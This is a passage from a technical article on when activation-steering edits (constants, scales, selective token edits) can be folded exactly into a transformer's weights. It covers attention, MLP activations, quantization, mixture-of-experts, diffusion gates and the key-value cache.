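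The constant comes closer to cancelling when it occupies pairs that rotate slowly. In a head of width 128 with RoPE's original settings, the fastest pair turns by 57° per token, while the slowest turns by less than 7° over 1,000 tokens. A key constant confined to the slowest pairs would add almost the same number to every score in a short text. Trained models seem to use this property. In many models, the first token draws a large share of attention. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) found that the fixed alignment between queries and this token's key lies in the parts of the head where rotation disturbs it least.

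With constants on both queries and keys, the full score is

(qᵢ + c_q)ᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ (kⱼ + c_k) = qᵢᵀRⱼ₋ᵢkⱼ + c_qᵀRⱼ₋ᵢkⱼ + qᵢᵀRⱼ₋ᵢc_k + c_qᵀRⱼ₋ᵢc_k

The last term depends only on distance, not on the text. *Relative Positions Generalize* shows that for a component shared by all queries and keys, such a term is a weighted sum of cosines, one for each pair. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that even if every token has the same input, a rotary head generally spreads its attention unevenly.

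The result changes again if a hook adds the constant c after the rotation. Adding c to the keys adds a term (Rᵢqᵢ) · c to the attention score, which is the same for every j and so cancels in an ordinary softmax. Adding c to the queries adds c · (Rⱼkⱼ), which does not cancel. The query edit also can't be folded into the query projection, because a bias b would have to satisfy Rᵢb = c at every position i, and Rᵢ changes with i. RoPE doesn't rotate values, so it doesn't affect the sum-to-one proof.

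### Queries

Adding a constant vector c_q to every query changes attention with or without rotary positions. Without them, it adds c_q · kⱼ to the score of token j. This amount depends on token j but not on the token attending to it. If the added amount, after the usual division by the square root of the head dimension, is 2 larger for one token than for another, the ratio of the first token's attention weight to the second's rises by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. With rotary positions, the added amount also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

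A query bias can strongly affect attention. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which has query biases and no rotary positions, on 300 pieces of natural language, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average share of attention that tokens in the second half of each piece gave to the first token. It was 56.3% across most layers, and setting every query bias to zero cut it to 25.1%.

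The query bias has this effect because the first token's keys line up with it. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the alignment to the first position's vector after it passes through the first layer's MLP. When they gave the first token the second position's vector instead, its share of attention fell to 1.7%, even with the query biases in place. The effect of a query bias therefore depends on features the keys already contain.

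It doesn't always dominate, either. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) splits the scores into the same four terms for small image and text encoders that learn left–right relations. In those encoders, the term without any bias contributed most.

Since the query constant acts inside the softmax, no bias after attention can replace it. It has to go into the query projection's bias, which many models lack.

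### Scaling queries and keys

A scaling vector on the output of the query or key projection folds into that projection's rows and bias. Multiplying every query entry by the same number concentrates attention if the number is greater than one and spreads it out if the number is between zero and one.

A scale applied after the rotary step can be folded only if it is the same for both entries of each rotated pair. For example, rotating the query pair (1, 0) by 90° gives (0, 1), and scaling by (2, 1) leaves it at (0, 1). Scaling first gives (2, 0), which rotates to (0, 2). With the scale (2, 2), both orders give (0, 2). An equal scale is a multiple of the identity, which commutes with every rotation of the pair, so it can be moved back into the projection and its bias. The proof in *QuantMLA* (2026) uses this fact.

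Some implementations pair entry i with the entry half a head further on rather than with its neighbour, so in a head of width 128, entry 5 is paired with entry 69. An engineer who assumes neighbouring pairs could give these two entries different scales, and the fold would no longer match the hook.

van Breugel and colleagues prove a more general version for low-precision inference, in which each pair can have both its own scale and its own fixed rotation. Queries get the inverse scale, so the scores stay the same. As printed, their theorem also allows reflections, but a reflection reverses the direction in which the pair turns with position and would change the scores. *QuantMLA* correctly restricts its version to rotations.

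A scale that is equal within each pair changes the scores in the same way whether it multiplies the queries or the keys. With grouped-query attention, scaling a shared key head has the same effect as scaling all of its query heads. A scale for only one query head has to go into that head's rows of the query projection.

### Norms on queries and keys

Some models apply an RMSNorm to each head's queries and keys before rotating them, as *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) describes for Qwen3-VL. The query is then Rᵢ(g ⊙ n(W_q u)), where u is the input to the projection, n divides by the root mean square, and g is the gain.

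A scale applied before this norm belongs in the projection's rows, and one applied after it belongs in the gain. For example, if a hook doubles the queries after the norm, doubling g reproduces the edit, but doubling W_q has no effect because the norm divides the factor out. If the hook acts after the rotation, the scale can go into the gain only if it is equal within each pair of dimensions that are rotated together. If all heads share one gain vector, a scale for a single head can't go into the gain.

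For added constants, the biases W_q v and W_k v remain exact, since the norm's input is the same in the folded and hooked models. But the key constant no longer cancels, even without rotary positions, because the norm turns it into a shift that varies between tokens. A query constant added after the norm can't be folded into an existing parameter, since RMSNorm has no bias.

### The final block in Qwen and Llama

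*Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested how much of a trained steering vector's effect passes through attention. The researchers took the vector trained at the end of the second-to-last block, which has only the last block left to pass through, and added it at different points inside the last block.

| Where the vector enters the final block | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After attention, before the MLP | Keeps over half of the gain | Keeps about 70% of the gain |
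| After the whole block | Similar to the last block's own vector | Similar to the last block's own vector |
| One query or key head | Little effect | Little effect |
| One value head | Head 1 closes the gap to the full gain; the others have little effect | No head closes the gap |

The last block's own vector is weaker than the one from the second-to-last block, with a mean accuracy of 29.4% against 36.9% in Qwen and 14.7% against 20.1% in Llama. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from what the final block does with the vector, and in both models the MLP accounts for much of it. Adding Qwen's vector just before the MLP made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", to write "calculations" instead of "solution", and to start comments in Python code.

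A single value head in Qwen could supply the rest because attention weights sum to one. A constant added to head 1's values therefore adds a fixed vector to the attention output, whatever the individual weights are, and the MLP receives this vector along with the steering vector. Qwen2.5's value biases could hold the constant.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* concludes that the steering vector leaves Qwen's attention pattern unchanged. The evidence is weaker than for the role of the MLP, because the researchers changed query and key heads one at a time, and small changes to many heads could add up. They also added the vector after the input norm in this test. In normal use, the vector passes through that norm, so it shifts the values by a different amount for each token. The paper acknowledges that its proof ignores the norm and calls this a strong assumption.

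In Llama, the researchers also tested whole heads, adding the vector to the input of one head alone or of all heads but one. No single head accounted for the remaining 30% of the gain, so they suggest that several heads contribute together. But as in Qwen, a new vector trained just after the final block's attention matched the original, with 19.9% accuracy against 20.1%. The original vectors may work partly through attention, but a bias on the final block's attention output projection can achieve the same accuracy without changing any query, key or value.

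## Activation functions, gates and mixtures of experts

The MLP is the other branch in which a constant can meet a nonlinear operation. Most edits inside it sit next to a linear layer and fold exactly, but only into the layer on their own side of the activation function φ. Three common choices for φ are

ReLU(u) = max(u, 0)

SiLU(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

GELU(u) = u · Φ(u)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u.

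### Constants on either side of an activation function

In an MLP without a gate, let W and b be the weights and bias of the up projection, and U and c those of the down projection. A constant v added just before the activation function φ can be folded into the up projection's bias, which becomes b + v. If v is added just after φ instead, it can be folded into the down projection's bias, which becomes c + Uv.

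Martens and colleagues used both folds at once. To make deep networks easier to train, they replaced φ(u) with γ(φ(αu + β) + δ), where the four Greek letters are fixed numbers shared by every unit in a layer. The preceding layer can absorb α and β, so that its weights become αW and its bias becomes αb + β. The following layer can absorb γ and δ, with new weights γU and new bias c + γδU1, where 1 is the vector of ones. (They print the first bias as b + β, which is correct at the start of training, when b is zero in their networks.)

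Neither kind of constant can move to the other side of φ. For example, ReLU(−1 + 0.5) = 0, but ReLU(−1) + 0.5 = 0.5. No constant added after ReLU has the same effect as adding 0.5 before ReLU, which raises the output by 0.5 when the input is 2 and by 0 when the input is −1. Smooth functions have the same problem. Adding 0.5 before SiLU raises the output by 0.52 at an input of 4 and by 0.31 at 0, but lowers it by 0.03 at −4.

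### Which scales can cross

Multiplying by a positive number s has the same effect before or after a ReLU, because ReLU(su) = s · ReLU(u). If a hook multiplies the inner activations of a ReLU MLP by positive numbers, an engineer can therefore rescale either the columns of the down projection or the rows and bias of the up projection. A negative scale can't be moved across the ReLU, since ReLU(−1 · 3) = 0 while −1 · ReLU(3) = −3.

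Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, note that a scale can also be moved through any other piecewise linear function if the function's breakpoints and offsets change with it. For example, ReLU6 caps its output at 6, so doubling its input is the same as doubling the output of a function that caps at 3. Scaling each channel differently would require each to have a different cap. To avoid this in MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, they replaced ReLU6 with plain ReLU, which lowered accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark only from 71.72% to 71.70%.

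For some activation functions, moving a scale from the output to the input changes its value. Doubling the input of squared ReLU, max(u, 0)², quadruples its output, so scaling the output by s is equivalent to scaling the input by √s.

Scaling the input of SiLU or GELU by s does not generally scale the output by s. SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76 but 2 · SiLU(1) ≈ 1.46, and GELU(2) ≈ 1.95 but 2 · GELU(1) ≈ 1.68. For SiLU, the ratio of SiLU(su) to s · SiLU(u) is (1 + e⁻ᵘ)/(1 + e⁻ˢᵘ), which depends on the input u. With s = 2, the ratio is 1.20 at u = 1 and 0.15 at u = −2. In an ungated MLP with either function, a scale applied before the activation function therefore has to be folded into the up projection, and a scale applied after it into the down projection.

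### Gated MLPs

A gated MLP computes W_d(φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x). The up projection has no activation function of its own, which makes scale factors easier to move but constants harder to move.

| Edit | Where it folds exactly |
|---|---|
| Add v to W_g x | Gate projection's bias |
| Add v to φ(W_g x) | No existing parameter |
| Add v to W_u x | Up projection's bias |
| Add v to the product | Down projection's bias, as W_d v |
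| Scale W_g x by s | Gate projection's rows and any bias |
| Scale φ(W_g x), W_u x or the product by s | Up projection's rows and any bias, or down projection's columns |

The last row holds for any φ and for negative scales, because s ⊙ (φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x) = φ(W_g x) ⊙ (s ⊙ W_u x). But if a model clips the up projection's output before the product, the scale must go into the down projection's columns.

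A constant on the up branch is exact as an up-projection bias, but it doesn't reach the down projection as a constant:

φ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x + v) = φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x + φ(W_g x) ⊙ v

The gate multiplies v by a different number for each token, and with SiLU that number can be negative. If one entry of the gate projection's output is 1 for one token and −1 for another, adding a constant 2 to the same entry of the up branch changes the product by 1.46 for the first token and −0.54 for the second. A bias on the down projection can't replace this edit because it adds the same vector for every token.

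A constant v added to φ(W_g x) cannot be folded into the MLP's existing weights and biases. It adds v ⊙ W_u x to the product φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x, which creates a new linear path W_d diag(v)W_u x through the branch. Storing that path would require a wider MLP or an extra matrix. This edit can be made by accident because, depending on the software, a hook on a gated MLP's activation function receives either φ(W_g x) alone or the full product, and only a constant added to the product can be folded.

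Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the pairs of matrices where one can be multiplied by c and the other divided by c without changing the output. The up and down projections form such a pair in ReLU and gated MLPs, but not in ungated GELU MLPs. Any bias on the up projection has to be scaled with its weights, while the gate and the down projection's bias stay unchanged. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) confirms that the gate projection can't be rescaled this way under SiLU. A gated MLP still has one free scale per inner channel, as many as a ReLU MLP of the same width.

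An engineer can therefore fold a scaling of the inner activations into the weights in two exact ways. Both give the same outputs, but the resulting models respond differently to further training. If one matrix is doubled and its partner is halved, the first matrix's gradient halves and the second's doubles. The common optimizer AdamW largely cancels differences in gradient size, so it takes about the same step in both matrices, which is too small relative to the enlarged matrix and too large relative to the shrunken one.

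Kim tested this by rescaling matrix pairs in a partly trained model of 123.8 million parameters. The edit barely changed the validation loss when training resumed, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than in an unedited run. Rebalancing the pairs periodically during training removed almost all the difference. Kim's scales grew exponentially with depth, so a mild steering scale should do less harm.

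Pruning can also depend on where a scale is stored. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled the query and key projections of a sentiment classifier without changing its predictions, then removed the 22 attention heads with the smallest gradients from both the original and the rescaled model. The rescaling changed four of the 22 choices. One pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. An engineer who plans to train or prune a folded model should keep the magnitudes of the paired matrices close to their original values.

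### Moving scales and biases for quantization

Quantization stores a network's numbers at low precision, often in 8 or 4 bits. Many numbers share one grid of allowed values, and a single large number makes the grid too coarse for the rest. If one channel's weights span −128 to 128, another's span −0.5 to 0.5, and both channels share an 8-bit grid, the second channel's weights round to zero.

Nagel and colleagues evened out such ranges by moving scales across ReLU. For each inner channel, whose weights have range r₁ in the first layer and r₂ in the second, they divided the first layer's row and bias by s = √(r₁/r₂) and multiplied the second layer's column by s. Both ranges become √(r₁r₂), so ranges of 8 and 0.5 both become 2. This step is exact, and it raised the 8-bit accuracy of MobileNetV2 from 0.11% to 69.91%.

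Dividing by an s below 1 enlarges the first layer's bias, which widens the range of the activations. Nagel and colleagues therefore moved part of the bias, a constant c, across ReLU as well. They subtracted c from the first layer's bias and added W₂c to the second layer's, using

ReLU(u − c) + c = ReLU(u) whenever u ≥ c ≥ 0

Folding is exact only for inputs u above the threshold c = max(0, β − 3γ), where β and γ are the mean and standard deviation of u according to the preceding batch normalization. If u follows a normal distribution, 99.865% of its values lie above β − 3γ. With β = 5 and γ = 1, c is 2, so an input of 4 still gives 4, but a rare input of 1 gives 2.

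Absorbing the biases lowered full-precision accuracy from 71.70% to 71.57%, as expected from an approximation. It raised 8-bit accuracy from 69.91% to 70.92%, because the activations could be quantized on a finer grid. A steering constant could be moved through ReLU in the same way for units that are almost always active. SiLU has no exactly linear section, so the move would be approximate even for large inputs.

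They also used a bias to correct the average error from rounding the weights. If rounding changes W by E, the layer's output changes by Ex. This error varies with the input, but its mean is a constant vector that can be subtracted from the layer's bias. On the original MobileNetV2, this correction alone raised 8-bit accuracy from 0.12% to 52.02%. Combined with the scale and bias moves, it brought accuracy to 71.19%.

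*SmoothQuant* (2022) applied scale migration to large language models, where a few activation channels are far larger than the rest. It divides channel j of a linear layer's input by sⱼ and multiplies column j of the weights by the same number, with

sⱼ = (max |Xⱼ|)^α / (max |Wⱼ|)^(1−α)

Here Xⱼ is the channel's activations on some sample text and Wⱼ is the matching column of weights. With α = 0.5, if the activations reach 100 and the weights reach 1, then sⱼ = 10 and both reach 10 after scaling. The preceding norm or linear layer can absorb the division, so the method adds no operations at inference. If the preceding layer is a norm, every layer that takes its output as input must use the same s.

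*Outlier Suppression+* (2023) added a shift for channels whose values are not centred on zero. It subtracts the midpoint z of each channel's range and compensates by adding Wz to the bias of the layer that reads the channels. A channel that runs from 60 to 100 then runs from −20 to 20. LayerNorm's shift β can absorb the subtraction, but RMSNorm has no shift parameter to absorb it.

Both moves are exact before rounding, but they can't solve the harder problem of storing activations in 4 bits. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of about 200 works, explains that a channel scale only moves range between activations and weights, and the product of their maxima stays the same. The down projection is the worst case, since its inputs can contain values about a thousand times the median. The up projection could absorb the scale exactly, but a scale large enough to suppress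 those outliers creates equally troublesome ones in the down projection's weights.

With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 83.12 on Wikipedia text under SmoothQuant, compared with 5.47 unquantized. Five newer methods in Jokar's comparison reach 5.78 to 6.19, and most of them rotate the hidden states to spread outliers across channels. The figures come from two test protocols, which agree closely on the methods they share, and the gap between SmoothQuant and the newer methods is far too large for the protocol to explain.

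A rotation mixes channels, so it can't be moved past an elementwise activation function or the product in a gated MLP. Methods that rotate the down projection's input therefore usually compute that rotation at inference. A reordering of the channels can be moved past any function that treats all channels alike, as long as the gate, up and down projections all use the new order.

Some current methods still use scale migration as one step. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), a method for 4-bit weights, uses SmoothQuant's formula with α = 0.5. *W4A4 Quantization for Inference on Wan2.2-I2V-A14B* (2026) uses the formula for a video generator. It folds s into the weights, but the model still has to divide the activations by s each time it runs.

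Many recent models avoid the issue. According to Jokar, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking store their experts' weights in 4 bits without scale migration or rotation, and keep sensitive parts such as attention at higher precision. Kimi's developers also trained the model with the rounding in place. Other models, such as Qwen3-32B-AWQ, still fold in channel scales.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a block's single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a small linear layer called the router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. The branch outputs

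Σ r_e F_e(u)

where F_e(u) is the output of expert e, r_e is its routing weight, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. Suppose a hook adds v to this output. Different tokens use different experts, so an engineer who wants to fold v into the experts has to add it to the down-projection bias of every one. The branch then outputs

Σ r_e (F_e(u) + v) = Σ r_e F_e(u) + v Σ r_e

Adding v to every expert's output bias matches the hook's result only if the routing weights sum to one. Some models rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one. Others keep the softmax probabilities computed over all experts, so the chosen experts' weights sum to less than one. If two chosen experts have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for one token, and 0.3 and 0.1 for another, the stored bias moves the stream by 0.8v for the first token and 0.4v for the second.

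If the weights always sum to another fixed number, such as 2.5, the engineer can store v/2.5 and the fold is again exact. If the sum varies, dividing v by the average sum gives an approximation. The formula also assumes that the model multiplies each expert's output by its routing weight. A model that multiplies the expert's input instead would add the full v once for each chosen expert, so the bias should be v/k when k experts are chosen.

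Some models have a shared expert that runs on every token alongside the experts the router chooses, and it is a better place for v. If the model adds the shared expert's output with a weight of one, a single bias on that expert's down projection reproduces the hook exactly, whatever the routing weights sum to. This fails if the model multiplies the shared expert's output by a gate that depends on the token.

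Without a shared expert, putting v in the bias of the same block's attention output projection adds the right vector to the stream too early. The router and the experts then receive v as well, so it can change which experts run, which the original hook could not do within that block.

Scales are simpler. Multiplying the whole branch output by s gives

s ⊙ Σ r_e F_e(u) = Σ r_e (s ⊙ F_e(u))

so the engineer rescales the rows and any bias of every expert's down projection, including the shared expert's. The routing weights don't have to sum to one. Inside an expert, the rules for ordinary MLPs apply. Kim notes that each expert's up and down projections can trade their own scale regardless of routing, because the router's scores don't depend on either matrix.

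Folding an edit to the branch's input changes many more parameters. A constant added after the norm reaches the router and every expert's gate and up projections. With 128 experts and no shared one, an exact fold needs 257 biases, one for the router and two for each expert. The router's bias has to enter the scores that determine the routing weights, so a bias used only to select experts isn't enough.

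Routing also makes an exact fold harder to verify. The hooked and folded models add the same numbers in a different order, so rounding makes their hidden states differ slightly. If two experts in a later block have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one runs and make the outputs visibly different, even though the algebra is correct.

### Gates on a branch's output

Diffusion transformers, which generate images or video by removing noise over many steps, often multiply each branch's output by a gate before adding it to the stream:

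h′ = h + a ⊙ F

The model computes the gate a from the current timestep and often from the prompt. A bias v on the branch's last projection moves the stream by a ⊙ v, so its effect changes with a. If an entry of a is 0.1 at one step and 0.8 at another, a bias of 2 in that entry moves the stream by 0.2 at the first step and 1.6 at the second. Moving the stream by v itself at every step would require a bias of v divided elementwise by a, and a single stored vector can't provide this because a changes between steps.

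If the hook adds v before the gate, adding v to the bias reproduces the edit exactly, because the gate multiplies v in both models. If the hook adds v after the gate and the gate is a learned constant vector a, the engineer can add v/a (divided elementwise) to the bias instead, provided that a has no zero entries where v is nonzero. In a vision model, the bias of the patch-embedding layer can hold a constant edit at the start of the residual stream, since no gate lies between that bias and the stream.

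A scaling vector s doesn't have this problem, since s ⊙ (a ⊙ F) = a ⊙ (s ⊙ F). It folds into the rows and bias of the branch's last projection. If a linear layer outputs a directly, s can fold into that layer instead.

Many of these models also compute a shift from the timestep and prompt and add it to each branch's normalized input. If the layer that computes the shift is linear and has a bias, an engineer can add a constant to the branch's input by adding it to that bias, without changing the query, key and value projections.

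*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* found steering vectors that vary with the stage of generation. When a gate *a* multiplies a bias, the resulting shift also varies with the stage, but a fixed bias can reproduce such a steering vector only if each entry of the vector stays proportional to the corresponding entry of *a*.

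## Edits that apply at some token positions only

A layer adds its bias at every token it processes, including the system prompt, the user's message, any padding, the text the model generates and the beginning-of-sequence token that many models put before every text. Steering code often edits only some tokens, for example by skipping the prompt or editing a single token, and a stored bias can't reproduce that.

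### Which tokens the edit reaches

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write selective edits with a gate mₜ, which is 1 at the tokens to edit and 0 elsewhere:

hₜ → hₜ + mₜαv

A stored bias αv corresponds to mₜ = 1 at every position. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four sets of positions steered in earlier work: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, and all tokens. Only "all tokens" matches a bias. The term "full steering" is ambiguous. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) defines it as a gate of 1 at every position, while *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses it for steering at every generated token.

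Edits at prompt positions affect later tokens because those tokens attend to the prompt. Suppose a head in a later block gives equal weight to two prompt tokens with values 1 and 3 and a generated token with value 5, so it returns 3. If an edit raises all three values by 3, the head returns 6, but if the edit applies only to the generated token, the head returns 4.

Padding is harmless. The attention mask stops real tokens from attending to it, so a bias there changes only vectors that the software discards.

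### A test for a constant edit

An additive edit is constant if an engineer could write down the vector it adds before seeing the text. The engineer can check this by running the hook on several prompts and subtracting the hidden state before the edit from the one after it at every position, including the first token and some generated ones. The differences should all be equal up to rounding. A few prompts can miss a rare condition, so it also helps to read the hook's code for anything that depends on the position or the hidden state.

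The table shows the test's results for five edits, using v = (2, 0). The hidden state is (3, 4) at an early prompt token and (0, 5) at the last one. The classifier switches the edit on when the hidden state's first entry is below 1. The held feature is that same entry, set to 2.

| Edit | What varies | Change to (3, 4) | Change to (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector at all tokens | Nothing | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
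| Fixed vector at the last prompt token | The gate, with position | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Fixed vector switched on by a classifier | The gate, with the hidden state | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Fixed vector, then rescaling to the original length | The rescaling factor | (0.90, −0.88) | (1.86, −0.36) |
| Feature held at a set value | The amount added | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |

Only the fixed vector at all tokens folds exactly into a bias.

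The norm-preserving edit multiplies h + v by ‖h‖/‖h + v‖, which is 0.78 for the first hidden state and 0.93 for the second. The next RMSNorm removes this factor, so the next branch receives the same input as it would after plain addition. But the skip connection carries the rescaled stream forward. With a factor of 0.78, whatever later branches add has 1.28 times as much weight relative to the stream. If v is perpendicular to h and a tenth as long, the factor is 0.995, and a plain bias is a close approximation. Eshraghi and colleagues preserve the norm and clamp activations in every steering method they compare, so even their version with the gate always open is not a constant edit.

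Holding a feature at a value s along a unit direction d gives

h + (s − d · h)d = (I − ddᵀ)h + sd

This edit is affine, not constant. If it acts directly on a linear layer's output at every token, it can be folded into that layer by changing both the weights and the bias. If it acts at a single point on the residual stream, it can't be folded in, because the skip connection has no weights to change. Removing a direction there fails for the same reason.

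Making an edit conditional on the hidden state also rules out the affine fold. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear classifier to find tokens whose component along d is below a threshold. One of its methods raises that component to a target value and leaves all other tokens unchanged. Whether a token is edited and how much is added both depend on its hidden state.

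Some selective edits can be folded into the weights at the start of the residual stream. Adding v to one row of the token embedding table edits only that token, wherever it occurs. In a model with a learned position table, such as GPT-2, adding v to one row of that table edits only that position. With tied input and output embeddings, changing a token's row also changes that token's output score relative to the others, so the token edit requires separate tables.

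### How much the choice of positions matters

Gao and colleagues increased the steering strength until most outputs started to become corrupted, using difference-of-means vectors and answers of at most 32 tokens.

| Steered tokens | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

A strength of 20 would be well within the usable range for either model if the vector were added only at output tokens, but far beyond it if the same vector were stored as a bias. Anyone who converts a selective edit into a bias therefore has to retune the strength.

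Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for trading positions against strength. If aᵢ is the attention weight on token i, adding a vector with strength λ at a set of tokens has about the same effect on a head's output as adding it at token j alone with strength

β = λ(Σ aᵢ)/aⱼ

where the sum runs over the steered tokens. When the edit covers every token, the weights sum to one and λ = aⱼβ. If token j receives 5% of the attention, a strength of 10 there corresponds to 0.5 everywhere. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the smallest average mismatch of those they tried.

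The rule can suggest a starting strength for a bias, but not an exact replacement. It assumes that the vector leaves the attention weights unchanged. In addition, aⱼ differs between heads and between attending tokens. The rule also covers only a head's output, whereas a bias also changes each token's own residual stream.

Steering fewer tokens often preserves more of the model's ability. Zhu and Zhu steered either one token or five, starting at the last prompt token, in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models. The five tasks covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for mathematical answers. These short edits often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering every generated token, with less loss of accuracy on knowledge or mathematics questions. Steering every token had a stronger effect in some cases. In one example, editing only the last prompt token made the model begin its reply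 to a request for drug synthesis instructions with "Sorry", and it then refused the request without further steering. The effect can last beyond the opening words, since short edits also changed the format of final answers that came after a stretch of reasoning.

Eshraghi and colleagues compared ways of choosing which generated tokens to steer. They applied a toxicity-reducing vector to Gemma 2 2B and measured the perplexity of its answers to ordinary instructions, where lower means more fluent. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 41.2 when every generated token was steered, 30.2 when a random half were steered, and 24.5 when only the half least aligned with the target behaviour were steered. On two emotion targets, a gate that also depends on recent tokens kept 89–92% of the full effect while steering about half of the generated tokens.

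Herbster and colleagues found that both a fixed vector and their selective methods could restore honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct under a malicious system prompt. But the fixed vector lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and caused more repetition in long conversations. The selective methods vary the size of the edit as well as which tokens are edited, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing tokens.

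*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering and finds that prompts, too, can change hidden states strongly at some positions and barely at others. A bias adds the same vector at every position, so it imitates a prompt poorly even if the vector's direction is right.

### The first token

A bias always changes the first token's activations, which a hook that covers only generated tokens leaves unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test the first token separately, so steering it may be part of the reason they found a low limit for prompt-wide steering, or the limit may come entirely from steering the other tokens.

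The risk probably depends on the layer. Once the first token has developed its very large activations, adding a steering vector barely changes their direction. A vector added in an earlier block could interfere with the computation that produces those activations. An engineer can check by running the hook on all tokens, then on all tokens except the first. If the outputs differ noticeably, a bias will have side effects that the selective hook did not.

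### Cached keys and values

During generation, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose an engineer adds a bias to block 5's down projection halfway through a conversation. In block 6 and above, the cached keys and values come from the unedited stream, while new tokens' keys and values include the effect of v. In the earlier example, the head returns 4 when the folded model should return 6. The cache for blocks 1 to 5 is still correct, because those blocks compute their keys and values before the new bias acts.

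A hook that switches on at the same token produces the same mixture. Switching the biases on after the prompt, as Justin Ji recommends for the edited ITI models, therefore has the same effect as a hook that edits only generated tokens, as long as the software keeps the cache. The model predicts the first generated token from the last prompt token's hidden state, so if the hook covers that prompt token, the engineer has to switch the biases on before the model processes it.

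To get the folded model's output, the engineer has to discard the old cache and process the whole text again. The same applies to a cache that a server reuses between requests, such as one for a shared system prompt. If the engineer instead removes a bias, the cached tokens still carry the edit. Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that even one such token can affect what follows.

Folding avoids an inconsistency that selective hooks can have in multi-turn conversations. Suppose a hook edits only generated tokens. The model's first answer stays edited during the second turn if the software keeps its cache, but if the software processes the conversation again as a new prompt, the hook skips that answer. A bias folded in before the conversation starts edits the answer in both cases.

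The key-value cache can also store the effect of an edit that can't be folded into the weights. If a hook edits only a fixed opening, such as the system prompt, an engineer can run the hooked model on it once, save the resulting keys and values, and load them into the unmodified model for every request. This is exact even for a conditional or norm-preserving edit, because later tokens can't change the hidden states of earlier ones.

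### A last-layer vector and a one-word prompt

A vector added at the end of the last block doesn't change any cached keys or values, because no block comes after it. It affects the generated text only at positions where the model predicts a new token. Adding the vector to the bias of the last block's down projection therefore produces the same text as using a hook to add it from the last prompt token through the answer.

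*Small Vectors, Big Effects* examined such a vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it acted at every generated token. The researchers compared next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 mathematics problems. The vector raised the probability of the word "To" most, mainly at the first generated token. When they removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain, whether the model sampled its answers or always chose the most likely token.

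The pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was similar but weaker, with "Step" as the favoured first word. When the model always chose its most likely token, mean accuracy was 21.5% without the vector and 21.6% with it. Appending "Step" to the prompt did better than the vector. A plausible explanation, given in the paper, is that the vector can't vary with position, so it also disturbs later tokens. Applying the same vector only at the first generated token would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

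### When an edit does not fold

Keeping the hook is the safest choice because it preserves the intended edit exactly. This makes the most sense when the edit depends on a classifier or must leave most tokens unedited.

An engineer can also accept the all-token version if it passes tests. Its strength should start well below the hook's setting and rise gradually. The tests should measure both the target behaviour and unrelated abilities, and include long prompts, because the number of edited tokens grows with prompt length. This is most promising when the hook already covers nearly every token, or when a norm-preserving edit barely changes the length of h + v.

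Otherwise, the engineer can train the weights to imitate the edit. They run the hooked model on varied texts and train a copy without the hook until its next-token probabilities are close to the hooked model's. *Steer Like the LLM* uses a related objective in the opposite direction, fitting steering strengths at each position so that the hidden states match those a prompt produces. The engineer needs to train weights as well as biases, because changing only the biases would add the same offset at every token. Changing the weights can make the edit depend on the hidden state, which may contain enough information to distinguish a user's message from the model's answer. The match is approximate and may fail on texts unlike those used in training.

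## Trained weight updates that act like a constant vector

Folding turns a constant vector into a change in stored parameters. Training can do the reverse, changing a weight matrix in a way that shifts the hidden states of different tokens by almost the same vector. Several groups have reported this since 2025. Their evidence ranges in strength from vectors that are constant by construction to vectors that only produce a similar score.

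### When a weight update is nearly constant

Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW. The layer's output gains ΔWx, which depends on the input x. With x̄ for the average input over many tokens,

ΔWx = ΔWx̄ + ΔW(x − x̄)

The first term, ΔWx̄, is constant, so a bias could hold it. The second term averages to zero but differs between tokens. Because ΔWx̄ is the constant that approximates the update's output with the smallest mean squared error, the update acts like a constant vector to the extent that the second term is small.

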